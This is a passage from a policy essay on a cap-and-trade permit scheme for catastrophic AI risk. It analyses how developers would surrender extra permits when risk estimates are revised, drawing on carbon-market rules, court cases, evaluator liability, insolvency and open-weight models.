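An upward-only rule would therefore fall hardest on developers with new kinds of model or little testing history. It would give them a reason to test before release, which benefits the public. If A ran the new test then, it would declare either 200 or 400 and avoid the surcharge. After release, though, the same rule makes it expensive to learn more about the model's dangers. A regulator that wants a safety margin can lower the cap instead, which doesn't penalise the developers with the most to learn.

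The NRC gives operators no credit for good performance and doesn't count degraded conditions that were nobody's fault, such as random equipment failures. That makes sense when findings are used to identify which operators need more inspections. But a permit account has to match the total risk, so it also has to credit good performance.

Refunds are awkward because the regulator has already cancelled the permits. It could issue 50 new ones or let A surrender 50 fewer next year. Either way, next year's risk could rise to 1,050 units because last year was safer than anyone realised, although neither safety nor danger carries over from one year to the next. But a regulator that takes extra permits when developers underestimate risk has to return permits when they overestimate it, or even a perfectly calibrated developer will lose permits over time. A regulator that does not want to return permits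 could pay refunds in cash, provided it also takes cash for past excesses.

Even with full refunds, a developer whose permit gains and losses average zero may still lose money on average. Bad news about A's model may also be bad news about similar models, in which case their developers all need permits at once and the price rises. If A has a 1/4 chance of having to buy 150 permits at $1.2 million each and a 3/4 chance of receiving 50 permits worth $0.9 million each, its average loss is 1/4 × $180 million − 3/4 × $45 million = $11.25 million. It also has to find $180 million in the bad case. Developers whose models' risk is very uncertain would need spare permits or insurance under any true-up rule.

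### Real estimates may not average out

The average revision should be zero if evaluators reason well, but people often don't. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than was justified by the uncertainty they resolved. Excess movement in their test reflects a tendency to drift towards 50%, which is upwards for a rare event. If evaluators of AI risk have the same habit, charges will exceed refunds. Geopolitical questions are a weak guide to probabilities of a few hundred in a million, but the possibility of such a bias is a reason to track the average revision across all developers.

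In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An evaluator with this habit would raise A's estimate too far after a minor incident and have to lower it later. Without refunds, A would surrender permits for the highest estimate anyone reached during the year. After a serious incident, the evaluator would raise the estimate too little, and further increases would follow.

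A regulator can correct for some of this. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters who revised their estimates too much on one question tended to do so on others, so a regulator could track each evaluator's revisions and adjust for this tendency. They also found that prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount once they had removed very rapid fluctuations. That is some reason to combine several evaluators' estimates instead of relying on one.

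The timing of reviews can bias the estimates even when the evaluator reasons perfectly. If the regulator orders a new estimate only after an incident, it will record A's rise to 400 but miss the fall to 200 that should follow when the test finds nothing. A's account would stay at 250 in three cases out of four, and the average revision would be 37.5 units instead of zero. The regulator therefore has to order new estimates on fixed dates as well as after incidents. The six-monthly updates in the EU's Code of Practice would work if each included a fresh estimate. *CENTRY*, with its continual re-estimates, also separates passing changes in an AI system's behaviour from lasting changes in its risk, which are the ones a true-up should follow.

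### Changing what a permit is worth

The regulator could change how much risk each permit covers instead of demanding more permits from A. Karp and Traeger propose something similar for carbon, because the regulator doesn't know what it costs firms to cut emissions. In their scheme, the regulator issues a fixed number of certificates, Q, and announces a conversion function, q(p), before trading begins. When the market price of a certificate is p, each one covers q(p) tonnes. The cap is then Q × q(p), and a firm pays p/q(p) for each tonne.

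The regulator chooses the function so that the price per tonne equals the harm done by one more tonne. In the simplest case, every tonne does the same harm a, and the function is q(p) = p/a. For catastrophe permits, this rule would loosen the cap as the cost of safety rose and tighten it as the cost fell. If each unit did $1 million of harm, a rise in the permit price from $1 million to $1.2 million would make each permit cover 1.2 units, so 1,000 permits would cover 1,200 units.

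This version would respond in the wrong direction if it were used for true-ups. A needs 150 extra permits, so it bids up the price, which loosens the cap. The price can rise because safety has become more expensive or a model has proved more dangerous, and a function of price alone cannot distinguish the two. Karp and Traeger did not design it to do so. They set aside uncertainty about the damage from climate change as a largely separate problem. In some versions of their model, the cap should shrink as the price rises, because the same news makes emissions both costlier to cut and more harmful in the long run, but the regulator has to know in advance that the news will have both effects.

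A regulator could instead tie how much risk each permit covers to the risk estimates. Karp and Traeger compare their certificates to fishing quotas, which in many countries give the owner a share of the total catch while the regulator resets the total each period. Suppose the regulator wants to recover A's 150 units next year and makes each of the 1,000 new permits cover 0.85 units. With the same allocation as before, A loses 60 units of cover and B and C lose 45 each. This recovers all 150 units, but 60% of them come from B and C, even though the mistake was A's. Requiring A to surrender 150 permits is fairer and gives it a stronger reason to declare accurately.

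Revaluation works better when new science raises everyone's estimate, as with the improved test that adds 60% to every figure. The regulator could let each permit cover 1.6 of the newly measured units at first, then lower this to 1 over several years. Nobody would have to find permits that don't exist, and developers would have time to make their models safer. Until then, the public would knowingly accept more than 1,000 units of risk, so the regulator would have to justify the length of the transition.

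The two methods can be combined when a shared revision coincides with one developer's error. Suppose the better test raises A's estimate from 250 units to 400, the same proportional increase as everyone else's, and A's own mistake adds another 160. Each permit now covers 1.6 units, so A's 250 permits cover the first 400. A owes 160 ÷ 1.6 = 100 permits for its own mistake, and B and C owe nothing.

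Variable permits make trading harder. Karp and Traeger accept that firms would have to guess how much each permit will cover, though they expect traders to offer contracts for a fixed number of tonnes. They think clear rules announced in advance are worth that burden, and they criticise the EU's reserve mechanism because it adjusts the supply of permits through rules whose effects are hard to forecast. B buys permits to cover 450 units, so an unexpected cut from 1 unit per permit to 0.85 would leave 67.5 units uncovered. The regulator should therefore publish the schedule before developers trade, and apply any change only to permits it has not yet issued.

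## Making the developer pay: how compliance markets correct under-reported emissions

In carbon markets, a firm that under-reported its emissions usually has to surrender the missing permits itself, even if an outside checker approved its report. A regulator could treat an AI developer the same way, although carbon dioxide emissions are far easier to check than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

### The time allowed for ordinary corrections

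After each year ends, firms have a reconciliation period to count their emissions and buy any permits they lack. In the EU, a firm must submit an emissions report, checked by an accredited verifier, by 31 March and surrender its permits by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. In the US Acid Rain Program, which covers sulphur dioxide from power stations, federal rules set the deadline at 1 March. California's deadline is 1 November, under the California Air Resources Board's 2026 *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

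If the evidence about A's models arrives before the surrender date, the evaluator corrects the estimate to 400 units and A has until the deadline to buy 150 more permits, so it doesn't need a true-up. A longer reconciliation period therefore turns some true-ups into ordinary purchases. It may also help firms that are merely slow. The EU recently moved its surrender deadline from April to September, and *EU ETS non-compliance rate dips following surrender deadline extension* (Szabo, 2024) reported that the share of non-compliant installations and aircraft operators then fell below 3% for the first time in four years. One year's figure is weak evidence that the extension caused the fall.

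Under the California Code of Regulations' *Annual Compliance Obligation*, a firm surrenders permits each year for only 30% of the previous year's emissions, and surrenders the rest after the compliance period ends. If A surrendered 75 permits at first and the other 175 two years later, the regulator could include many revisions in the final surrender. Until then, though, the public would depend on A staying solvent.

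More time does not help if nobody has permits to sell. In the example, B and C need all of theirs, so A could cover last year's shortfall only with next year's permits. California generally doesn't allow this for ordinary surrenders, because an allowance must come from the budget of the year it covers or an earlier one. EU allowances, however, are valid from the first year of the ten-year period in which they are issued, so a firm can use this year's allowances for last year's emissions. A permit market for AI would need a rule like the EU's for true-ups, because trading alone cannot cover 1,150 units of risk with 1,000 permits.

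### California's formula for errors found later

Section 95858 of the California Code of Regulations, *Compliance Obligation for Under-Reporting in a Previous Compliance Period*, applies when a firm has surrendered its permits and CARB later discovers, through an audit or otherwise, that the firm under-reported its emissions. CARB's Executive Officer determines the correct figure and compares it with the one the firm used.

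If the difference is less than 5% of the original figure, the firm owes nothing more. If it is larger, the firm owes:

extra permits = corrected emissions − reported emissions − 5% of reported emissions

For A, the 5% is 12.5 units, so it would owe 400 − 250 − 12.5 = 137.5 permits. The regulator would have to round this or issue fractions of a permit.

The 5% works like an insurance deductible. A firm owes no permits for that first portion, however large its error. This avoids a sudden jump in the number of permits owed at the threshold. If A owed nothing at a revised risk of 262 units but 13 permits at 263, and permits cost $1 million each, A could spend millions disputing one unit. Under California's formula, A would owe half a permit at 263.

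A deductible rewards small understatements. Suppose A knows its true risk is 400 units and expects the regulator to find out. By declaring 381, it keeps the error just under 5% and permanently saves 19 permits. Declaring 250 would save only 12.5, because the tolerance is 5% of what A declares. If every developer understated its risk this way, the market could contain nearly 1,050 units of risk under a cap of 1,000 without anyone owing extra permits. The regulator could prevent this by holding back about 5% of permits when it sets the cap.

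Section 95858 provides no refunds for over-reporting, but its tolerance reduces the surcharge that an upward-only rule imposes on developers with uncertain estimates. A developer whose estimate is equally likely to move from 250 to 240 or 260 would owe nothing extra, instead of an average of 5 permits. If the estimate instead has a one-in-four chance of rising to 400, the average falls only from 37.5 permits to about 34.4. The tolerance therefore reduces the surcharge least for developers with the most uncertain models.

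A 5% tolerance also suits emissions better than catastrophic risk. Firms can calculate most emissions from fuel records and meters, whereas an estimate of AI risk can span a factor of several hundred, so almost any new evidence could move it by more than 5%. A tolerance of 50% would prevent many small disputes, but it would forgive 125 of A's 150 units. It is probably better to keep the tolerance small and require good evidence for a revision.

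The firm surrenders the extra permits at the next compliance date, using any permits accepted on that date. The firm therefore doesn't have to find old permits, but the shortage moves into the following year. California's heavier charge for late surrender applies only if the firm misses this second date.

If CARB decided in mid-October, the firm would have only about two weeks' notice before the November deadline. The California Code of Regulations allows six months when a firm is short because the state has invalidated an offset credit, and a true-up rule should allow a similar period. Otherwise, developers would have to buy hundreds of permits in a few days from sellers who knew they were desperate.

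CARB has eight years to find an error, counted from the deadline for verifying the original report. Most AI models would be out of use long before then, although a search of their records could still reveal a problem, as Anthropic's search for old incidents did. A long period also leaves every developer with several years of possible debts. A regulator might choose three years for honest errors and a much longer period for concealment, so that a developer could not escape by hiding evidence until time ran out.

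California's latest reforms left these rules unchanged. The reforms took effect on 1 September 2026, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026), and CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* does not list section 95858 among the affected sections. CARB also reports nearly 100% compliance over the programme's 13 years. That is an encouraging sign that firms are willing to surrender permits they know they owe, but the figure can't include undetected under-reporting.

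### The sugar refinery and the paper mills

The EU's highest court has considered whether a firm should also pay a penalty when its approved report turns out to be wrong. The firm, Nordzucker, ran a sugar refinery in Germany. It reported 40,288 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2005 but left out 2,673 tonnes from drying sugar beet pulp. An independent verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered 40,288 allowances on time.

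Nordzucker had a plausible excuse for under-reporting its emissions. In 2004, Germany's environment ministry had told the sugar industry's trade association that drying facilities were outside the trading system, although large enough steam boilers were generally covered. Nordzucker concluded that it did not have to report steam used for drying. The German trading authority disagreed. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered the missing 2,673 allowances in April 2007, but the authority still fined it €106,920 that December.

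Nordzucker's penalty was €40 for each missing tonne, the rate for the system's first three years. The EU's trading law requires every country to charge a fixed penalty when a firm fails to surrender enough allowances by the deadline. Nordzucker argued that it had met the deadline because it had surrendered allowances for all the emissions in its verified report. Two German courts agreed, and a third asked the EU court for a ruling.

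In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the automatic penalty did not apply because Nordzucker had surrendered allowances for its emissions "as verified", which is what the law required. The court also found that an automatic fine would be disproportionate, since a firm acting in good faith could not predict with enough certainty what a later official check would find. It left each country free to set penalties for incorrect reports, provided the authorities considered the firm's behaviour, including whether it had acted honestly or fraudulently.

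The Court of Justice of the European Union had been much less forgiving two years earlier, in *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013). Two Swedish paper companies had emitted 10,828 and 42,433 tonnes in 2006. They held enough allowances but missed the deadline for surrendering them, which they blamed on an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden fined them €433,120 and €1,697,320, again €40 a tonne. The court upheld the automatic penalty and ruled that national judges could not reduce it. Only an unforeseeable event outside the companies' control that made it impossible to comply could have excused them.

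The paper companies paid more than €2 million despite having a permit for every tonne, whereas the sugar company emitted 2,673 tonnes without permits and avoided the automatic fine. The difference is in what each firm could have known. The paper companies knew how many allowances they owed and had four months to surrender them. The court also wanted a strict deadline because firms might otherwise delay surrendering allowances to speculate on prices.

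The same division would work for AI permits. If A's approved declaration is 250 units and it surrenders only 200 permits by the deadline, it should pay an automatic penalty for the missing 50. If it surrenders all 250 and the evaluator later raises the estimate to 400, any penalty should depend on how the mistake happened.

German officials worried that a firm could mislead its verifier and then use the verifier's approval as a defence. The court's adviser, Wahl (2015), in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG*, replied that countries could and should punish such fraud severely under their own laws. Wahl also noted that EU law did not expressly require a firm to surrender more allowances if officials found extra emissions after the deadline. German law did, and Wahl thought that such national rules would strengthen the system. A permit law for AI should explicitly require developers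 to surrender extra permits when a model proves riskier than declared, so that nobody can argue that the evaluator's approval ended the obligation.

The March 2024 consolidated version of the EU law still ties the number of allowances to emissions "as verified" (European Union, 2024). It sets the deadline at 30 September and the automatic penalty at €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation. The European Commission proposed a revision of the trading system in July 2026, but it has to be negotiated with member states, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

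### Supplying the missing permits and paying a penalty

Nordzucker faced a demand for 2,673 allowances and a fine of €106,920. It surrendered the allowances before the authority imposed the fine. The allowances covered emissions that had occurred, while the fine was meant to punish a breach of the rules.

Markets combine these demands in different ways:

| Rule | Missing allowances | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
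| California, error found later | Owed, minus 5% of reported emissions | None under section 95858 if the firm pays by the next compliance date |
| EU, missed deadline | Owed in full | Automatic, €100 per tonne |
| EU, error found after approval | National law can require them | No automatic penalty; national penalty depends on conduct |
| UK, missed deadline | Owed in full | £100 per allowance |
| UK, error found after approval | Owed in full | £20 per allowance |

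The UK, which has run its own carbon market since 2021, takes a middle course. *Part 7 Enforcement*, the section of its trading law that covers penalties, sets two rates, and the lower one applies if the regulator finds that emissions exceeded the figure in a verified report. Both rates rise with inflation. An operator that pays the fine still owes the missing allowances. *Authority Response to consultation on amendments to existing civil penalties* (UK ETS Authority, 2024), published by the governments that run the market, states the principle that "allowances should always be surrendered to cover emissions".

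The rules give very different results for the same case. Nordzucker left out emissions equal to 6.6% of what it reported, a shortfall of 2,673 allowances. Under California's formula, it would have owed only about 659 of those allowances and no penalty. Under the UK's rule, it would have owed all 2,673, plus a penalty of £53,460 before adjusting for inflation. The UK rule protects the cap better, and its lower fine still gives firms a reason to check their reports.

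Simply replacing the permits can leave a developer better off than if it had declared correctly. Suppose A sold its 150 permits for $1 million each and bought 150 at the same price a year later. It would have had the use of $150 million for a year, which is worth $7.5 million at 5% interest. If the price had fallen to $800,000 by then, A would have gained another $30 million. The regulator should charge A interest even if the mistake was innocent, because the charge only removes a benefit A should never have had. The regulator could also remove gains from falling prices, though it would then be fair to allow for losses when prices rise.

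The UK already divides its penalty for operating without a required permit into one part for the costs the firm avoided and another to punish it, according to the UK ETS Authority. When a hospital or small emitter fails to report that it no longer qualifies for the scheme's lighter rules, for example, the regulator may add 10% of the avoided costs or £2,500, whichever is higher.

A developer that deliberately understates its risk should face a penalty in addition to surrendering the missing permits. If the regulator catches only half of these understatements, a developer that hides 150 units will surrender only 75 permits for them on average. To remove this advantage, a developer that is caught would have to give up twice the value of the shortfall, for example by surrendering 150 permits and paying a fine equal to the price of another 150. The additional penalty should be a fine rather than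 more permits, because cancelling 300 permits for 150 units of risk would leave fewer for other developers that need them and raise the price they pay.

Regulators also have a reason to be lenient towards a firm that reports its own mistake. An earlier UK rule, *Failure to surrender allowances*, spared a firm the full penalty on unreported emissions if the regulator had calculated them at the firm's request. A permit regulator could likewise waive the fine but still collect the permits and the interest. Developers would have less to fear from reporting a problem, and the cap would still hold.

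### Can a developer rely on its evaluator?

The developer is the obvious party to charge for the shortfall. It decides what the model can do, who can use it and which safeguards protect it. Its staff work with the model every day, while an outside evaluator may see it for a few weeks. The developer can also run more tests before declaring the model's risk, or keep some spare permits in case the declared risk is too low. If it sells all its spare permits instead, it keeps the money.

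But A may have done everything the law required. It gave the evaluator its records, accepted the evaluator's figure and surrendered 250 permits. If the evaluator's approval gives no protection, every developer has to treat its surplus permits as provisional. Developers may then refuse to sell permits that others need, which would make the market less useful.

The German appeal court in Nordzucker's case gave the verifier's approval great weight. In its view, the verified report determined how many allowances the firm had to surrender. If the same principle applied to A, it would still owe only 250 permits, leaving 150 for somebody else to cover. The public would bear the cost of every evaluator's mistake unless B or a reserve paid. Developers would also look for evaluators whose mistakes tended to favour them.

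The EU court's approach is better suited to a permit market. After Nordzucker had supplied the allowances, the court let it rely on the approval as a defence against the automatic penalty. Approval is good evidence that a developer behaved responsibly, but it doesn't make the model safer. A should therefore supply the permits if the facts behind the higher estimate were available when it made its declaration, but it shouldn't be punished if that declaration was honest.

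The risk of A's models is harder to measure than Nordzucker's emissions were. Once everyone agreed that the drying counted, there was little doubt that it had produced 2,673 tonnes. But two competent evaluators could study the same evidence about A's models and arrive at 250 and 400 units without either making an obvious mistake. If the regulator always adopted the later figure, A could owe $150 million merely because the second evaluator was more pessimistic.

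If the second evaluator can't point to anything the first one missed, and they disagree only about how to weigh the evidence, the regulator could average their estimates. The average of 250 and 400 is 325, which would reduce the true-up to 75 permits.

A developer may also under-declare because it followed official advice. Suppose the regulator tells A that it doesn't have to count models used only by its own staff, then changes its mind. A should count those models from the date of the new advice, but a reserve should supply the permits for the earlier period, because A could hardly have declared the models correctly when the regulator had told it to leave them out. Wahl thought that authorities should consider whether they had misled a firm when deciding on its penalty. In a permit market, clear and specific advice from the regulator should also affect who supplies the permits. Nordzucker's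 case for such relief would have been weaker, because the ministry had written in its letter that large boilers were generally covered.

### Should the evaluator share the cost?

If A disclosed everything and the evaluator made a careless mistake, it seems unfair for A to bear the whole cost. Making evaluators partly liable would also give them a reason to take more care. The EU's emissions trading law, however, requires only the firms that emit to surrender allowances. It deals with verifiers by requiring the Commission to set rules for accrediting them and for withdrawing their accreditation.

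Making an AI evaluator pay for the full shortfall would probably leave few evaluators. Suppose a developer paid $2 million for its evaluation and permits cost $1 million each. If the evaluator's mistake left the developer 150 permits short, the evaluator would owe $150 million, or 75 times its fee. A small company or non-profit could not pay that, and might refuse the work unless it could buy insurance. The biggest evaluators might survive, but a market with only one or two of them would offer fewer independent opinions.

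Liability could also distort the estimates. An evaluator that has to pay for underestimates but not overestimates will protect itself by giving high figures. If it put A's risk at 400 units when its honest estimate was 250, A would have to surrender 150 extra permits that B could have used. The cap would then restrict useful models for no good reason. Regulators should judge evaluators on errors in both directions, over many evaluations, and withdraw accreditation from those whose estimates are persistently biased or careless.

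Evaluators could also face a limited financial penalty for negligence. For example, A could recover up to five times the evaluator's fee, or $10 million in this case, if it proved that the evaluator had ignored evidence or failed to follow accepted methods. A would still owe the regulator all 150 permits during the dispute. The $10 million is less than 7% of the permits' price, but it is enough to make an evaluator careful, and an evaluator could insure against it.

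A developer that withheld evidence should recover nothing from the evaluator, and the evaluator should not pay for a danger that no accepted method could have revealed. The regulator should choose the evaluator and set its fee, even if the developer pays the bill. If the developer chooses, the evaluator has a commercial reason to give low risk estimates, and a penalty of five times the fee may not deter an evaluator that hopes for many years of work.

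## When the developer cannot deliver the permits

A regulator can order A to surrender 150 more permits, but A may be unable to comply. Its rivals may have none to spare or may charge an extortionate price, and A may not have the money to pay even a fair one. A can reduce the number it owes by restricting or withdrawing its model, but not if it has already published the model for anyone to download.

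### Buying permits from rivals

Suppose A has to supply the 150 permits next year, when the regulator again issues 1,000. If nobody changes their models, A needs 400 permits for that year's risk, B needs 450 and C needs 300. The 150 permits A still owes bring the total to 1,300. The developers therefore have to cut 300 units of risk between them, and A has nobody to buy permits from until one of them starts cutting.

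B is short of permits too, so A's most likely seller is C, which could free some by restricting its own models. Suppose this costs C $1 million per permit, and A would pay up to $3 million per permit rather than take its model offline for part of the year. C knows that A is desperate, so it can ask for nearly $3 million. A would then pay almost $450 million for permits that cost C $150 million to free. C might even refuse to sell, hoping to win A's customers. In a carbon market with thousands of firms, a single seller rarely has this much power.

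Even markets with many firms can run short of permits. RECLAIM, a permit market for air pollution around Los Angeles, included more than 350 facilities in 2000, when demand for electricity surged and power stations needed more permits to emit nitrogen oxides. *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), by the local regulator, South Coast AQMD, shows that the average price of permits for 2000 rose from $4,284 a ton in 1999 to more than $45,000 in 2000. The price peaked at $124,000 a ton in 2001, according to South Coast AQMD.

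Many firms had put off installing pollution controls while permits were cheap, and could not install them quickly once prices rose. Power producers could pass the cost of permits on to their customers, so they kept buying and left other industries struggling to find any. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also found evidence that some firms openly exceeded their limits because they earned more from the extra production than they would pay in penalties. Its review, *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District’s Regional Clean* (2002), drew on interviews with firms, regulators, brokers and environmental groups.

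In 2001 the regulator took power producers out of the main market and let them pay $7.50 a pound ($15,000 a ton) into a fund for emissions above their allocation. The fund invested in reducing emissions elsewhere. A similar fee would limit what C could charge A, but it would protect the cap only if the fund could find real reductions in catastrophic risk to buy.

RECLAIM's audits made permits scarcer. Early in the program, the regulator fell several years behind on audits, and a firm that failed an audit of an earlier year had to cover the excess with current permits. EPA found that firms therefore often kept spare permits as insurance instead of selling them. AI developers would have the same reason to hoard if they could owe a true-up at any time and had to deliver the permits immediately.

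### More time, or next year's permits

Giving A more time to deliver the permits may do little by itself. Most economic models assume that firms surrender permits as they pollute, but in real markets they do so once a year or even once every three years. Hasegawa and Salant (2014), in *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance*, cite a 2013 result by Holland and Moore that this delay doesn't change emissions or prices, provided the government adds no permits between surrender dates. Roughly, a firm that pollutes in June uses up a permit it could have sold, whether it surrenders that permit in June or December.

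It matters more which permits the regulator accepts. A later deadline helps far more if A can surrender the next year's permits, as firms in the EU can.

If developers expect the regulator to sell extra permits just before the deadline, they have a reason to wait for the sale instead of making their models safer. The regulator should therefore announce the size and price of any such sale before trading begins.

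Unlike an ordinary surrender, a true-up also comes as a surprise, because A didn't know about the debt when it decided how to run its model. A grace period after the revision would let A or C reduce their risk and free permits. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a similar rule that let countries keep buying permits until 100 days after the date set for completing the expert review of their final year's emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005).

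If A still can't find enough permits, the regulator can deduct the shortfall from A's next allocation. In the EU, a firm that misses the deadline pays a fine and still has to surrender the missing allowances with the following year's, under the rule at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bitter v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015). Kyoto's rules multiplied a country's excess emissions by 1.3 and deducted the result from its allocation for the next period. In California, a firm that surrenders late must hand over four times the number of missing permits, under the California Air Resources Board's *Untimely Surrender of Compliance Instruments by a Covered Entity*.

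With a shortfall of 150 permits and an allocation of 400 next year, A would fare very differently under the three rules:

| Rule | Permits A gives up | Left from A's next 400 | Permits cancelled | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU carry-over | 150 | 250 | 150 | A fine for each missing permit |
| Kyoto deduction | 195 | 205 | 195 | A recovery plan and a ban on selling permits |
| California late surrender | 600 | None, and A must find 200 more | 150 | The other 450 go back to auction |

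Kyoto's extra 30% works like interest. Its first period lasted five years, so the 30% came to about 5.4% a year. In an annual market, the full 30% would be added every year, which would be much harsher. If A's risk stayed at 400 units and it bought no permits, its deduction would grow from 195 to about 254, then 330, and then 428 in the fourth year, which is more than A's whole allocation.

A developer that covers its shortfall from its next allocation therefore also needs to reduce its risk. Kyoto's rules gave a country that had exceeded its limit three months to submit a plan explaining why it had done so and how it would meet the next limit. The plan's timetable could run for up to three years. For A, ordinary interest and a ban on selling permits until it has surrendered those it owes would be enough. The regulator should also fix A's next allocation in advance, so that A can't ask for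 a larger one to offset the deduction.

California's multiple is mainly a punishment. The regulator cancels one quarter of the permits, which covers the original shortfall, and sends at least three quarters back to auction, where other firms can buy them. The cap therefore shrinks by 150 permits rather than 600. The punishment also rises with the permit price, unlike a fixed fine, which firms may choose to pay when permits become expensive.

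But the regulator can return permits to the market only after A has found them. A would need 600 of the 1,000 permits in existence, generally within five days of the next auction or reserve sale settling, which would make the squeeze much worse. California accepts permits from future years for this purpose, and it doesn't multiply the debt again if the firm misses the second deadline. It also applies the multiple only to firms that surrender late, not to those that have just learned of an old error. The regulator of a permit market with three developers should be at least as cautious. It could apply the multiple to a developer that could surrender the permits it owes but doesn't, and let others use permits from their next allocation.

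### When the developer has no money

A developer that has closed will not receive another allocation of permits. Ziegelwerk Höxter, a German brickworks, stopped operating in September 2011 and entered insolvency proceedings that November. The authorities treated Sandra Bitter, the lawyer administering the insolvency, as the plant's operator and asked Bitter to report its 2011 emissions and surrender allowances to cover them. Bitter replied that the plant had closed before the proceedings began, so any debt should be handled with the other creditors' claims.

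The authorities estimated that the company had failed to surrender allowances for 3,323 tonnes and fined it €332,300, or €100 a tonne. A Berlin court doubted that the amount was proportionate, partly because allowances had become much cheaper. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the rate without a full hearing because its earlier ruling on the Swedish paper mills had already settled the question. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the authorities should be paid before other creditors.

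A fine on an insolvent company mostly takes money from the people it owes, such as its suppliers and lenders, rather than from whoever failed to buy the permits. The prospect of a fine also has little effect on a company close to failure. Suppose a $20 million safety test would reduce A's chance of owing $150 million for permits from 50% to 10%. If A can pay such a bill, it should run the test, because doing so reduces its average cost from $75 million to $35 million, including the test.

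Now suppose A has only $40 million. Without the test, it has a 50% chance of losing everything, an average loss of $20 million. With the test, it spends $20 million and has a 10% chance of losing the rest, an average loss of $22 million. A saves an average of $2 million by skipping the test. Raising the bill to $600 million doesn't change this, because A still can't lose more than $40 million.

This problem may be worse for AI developers than for brickworks. The evidence that raises A's risk estimate may also drive away its customers and investors, so A could lose much of its value just when it owes extra permits.

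Philadelphia Energy Solutions (PES), an American oil refiner, went bankrupt twice while owing permits, in its case biofuel credits. US law requires refiners to blend biofuel into their petrol and diesel or buy credits from firms that do. PES blended little or none. Before its first bankruptcy, in January 2018, it delayed buying credits and sold some that it held, according to *U.S. offers bankrupt refiner $10 million cap on biofuel obligation* (Kelly, 2020).

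By then PES owed 467 million credits, which it estimated would cost $350 million, according to a court filing by Growth Energy (2018), a biofuel trade group that opposed the eventual settlement. The company was adding an estimated 97 million more in the first quarter of 2018. The government settled for 138 million credits, about a quarter of the combined total, because PES couldn't afford the rest, according to EPA's *PES Holdings, LLC, et. al. Bankruptcy Renewable Fuel Standard Settlement*.

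The settlement also required PES to surrender credits every six months instead of once a year, which would limit how much it could owe at any time. A fire shut the refinery in June 2019, and PES went bankrupt again, owing up to 161.8 million credits. Under the second settlement, described in EPA's *2020 PES Holdings, LLC, et. al. Bankruptcy Renewable Fuel Standard Settlement*, the company had to spend $10 million on credits and up to $12 million more if it received a tax refund. Court documents had put the full cost at $35 million, Kelly reported. More frequent surrenders had left PES with a smaller debt than in 2018, but the government still couldn't collect all of it.

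A regulator can require a deposit before deployment so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer staying solvent. The regulator or a trustee should hold the deposit, so that the developer can't spend it and other creditors have no claim to it. The regulator returns it once the period for finding errors has ended.

If A deposits $150 million in cash, the regulator can buy 150 permits at $1 million each, but only 50 if a squeeze raises the price to $3 million. Depositing 150 permits instead avoids this problem, but A then can't sell them to B, so the market has room for only 850 units of risk even if A's estimate was right. A could compromise by depositing 50 permits, selling the other 100, and leaving the $100 million from the sale with the regulator until the review period ends.

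The size of the deposit should depend on how far the estimate might rise. If A's evaluator thinks A's risk could reach 400 units, a deposit worth 150 permits makes sense, while a developer whose estimate could rise by only 10 units could deposit much less. Deposits would make it harder for small companies to enter the market. A small developer could instead buy a bond, in which a bank or insurer promises to supply the permits if the developer cannot. The bank or insurer would have its own reason to check the developer's safety, but it would need enough money to cover a revision that affected several developers at once.

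### Withdrawing or restricting the model

A can also reduce the number of permits it needs. Suppose it has one model, and the evaluator discovers on 1 July that the model's risk has been 400 units since January. If A keeps the model running all year, it needs 400 permits. If A withdraws it that day, the average risk for the year is:

0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 0 = 200

Withdrawing the model therefore saves A 200 permits. A has already surrendered 250, so it no longer has to buy the remaining 150 and can reclaim 50 if the regulator gives refunds.

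Withdrawal also limits how much C can charge. If six months offline would cost A $600 million in profit, A should withdraw its model once permits cost more than $3 million each, since 200 permits would then cost more than $600 million. EPA found that several facilities in Los Angeles similarly shut down temporarily because selling their permits had become more profitable than production.

A owes far fewer extra permits if the evaluator finds the error early and A withdraws the model quickly. If the evaluator finds the error on 1 November, A needs about 333 permits for the first ten months, even if it withdraws the model immediately. It has surrendered 250, so it still owes about 83.

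A may not have to withdraw the model. If it could reduce the risk to 100 units for the second half of the year, the average would be 250 and A would owe nothing more. It might do this by blocking dangerous requests, removing the model's access to certain tools or letting only vetted customers use it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted models already in use by extending its biological-weapons filters to its contractor platforms.

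A developer can also return to an earlier version. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after an update made it excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update in April 2025, three days after releasing it. The concern was users' wellbeing rather than catastrophe, but the case shows that a developer that controls the only copies of a model can replace it within days.

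Total risk may fall by less than A's own risk does, because some of A's customers will probably move to B, which then needs more permits for the extra use. A also has to stop using the model internally or surrender permits for the risk that remains.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and share copies. The developer can delete its download page, but it can't delete those copies or make people install a safer version. Users can also remove safety filters and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

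An evaluator should therefore estimate the risk of published weights without safeguards that users can remove. Suppose a model carries 100 units of risk a year while the developer controls it, but 200 in the first year after publication because users can remove its safeguards. If the risk then halves every year as defences improve and people move to newer models, the total is:

200 + 100 + 50 + … = 400

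The developer should have to supply all 400 permits before publishing the weights, because it can't stop the later risk and might be bankrupt by the time that risk arises. By contrast, a developer that keeps control of the model needs 100 permits for the first year and can withdraw the model before the second.

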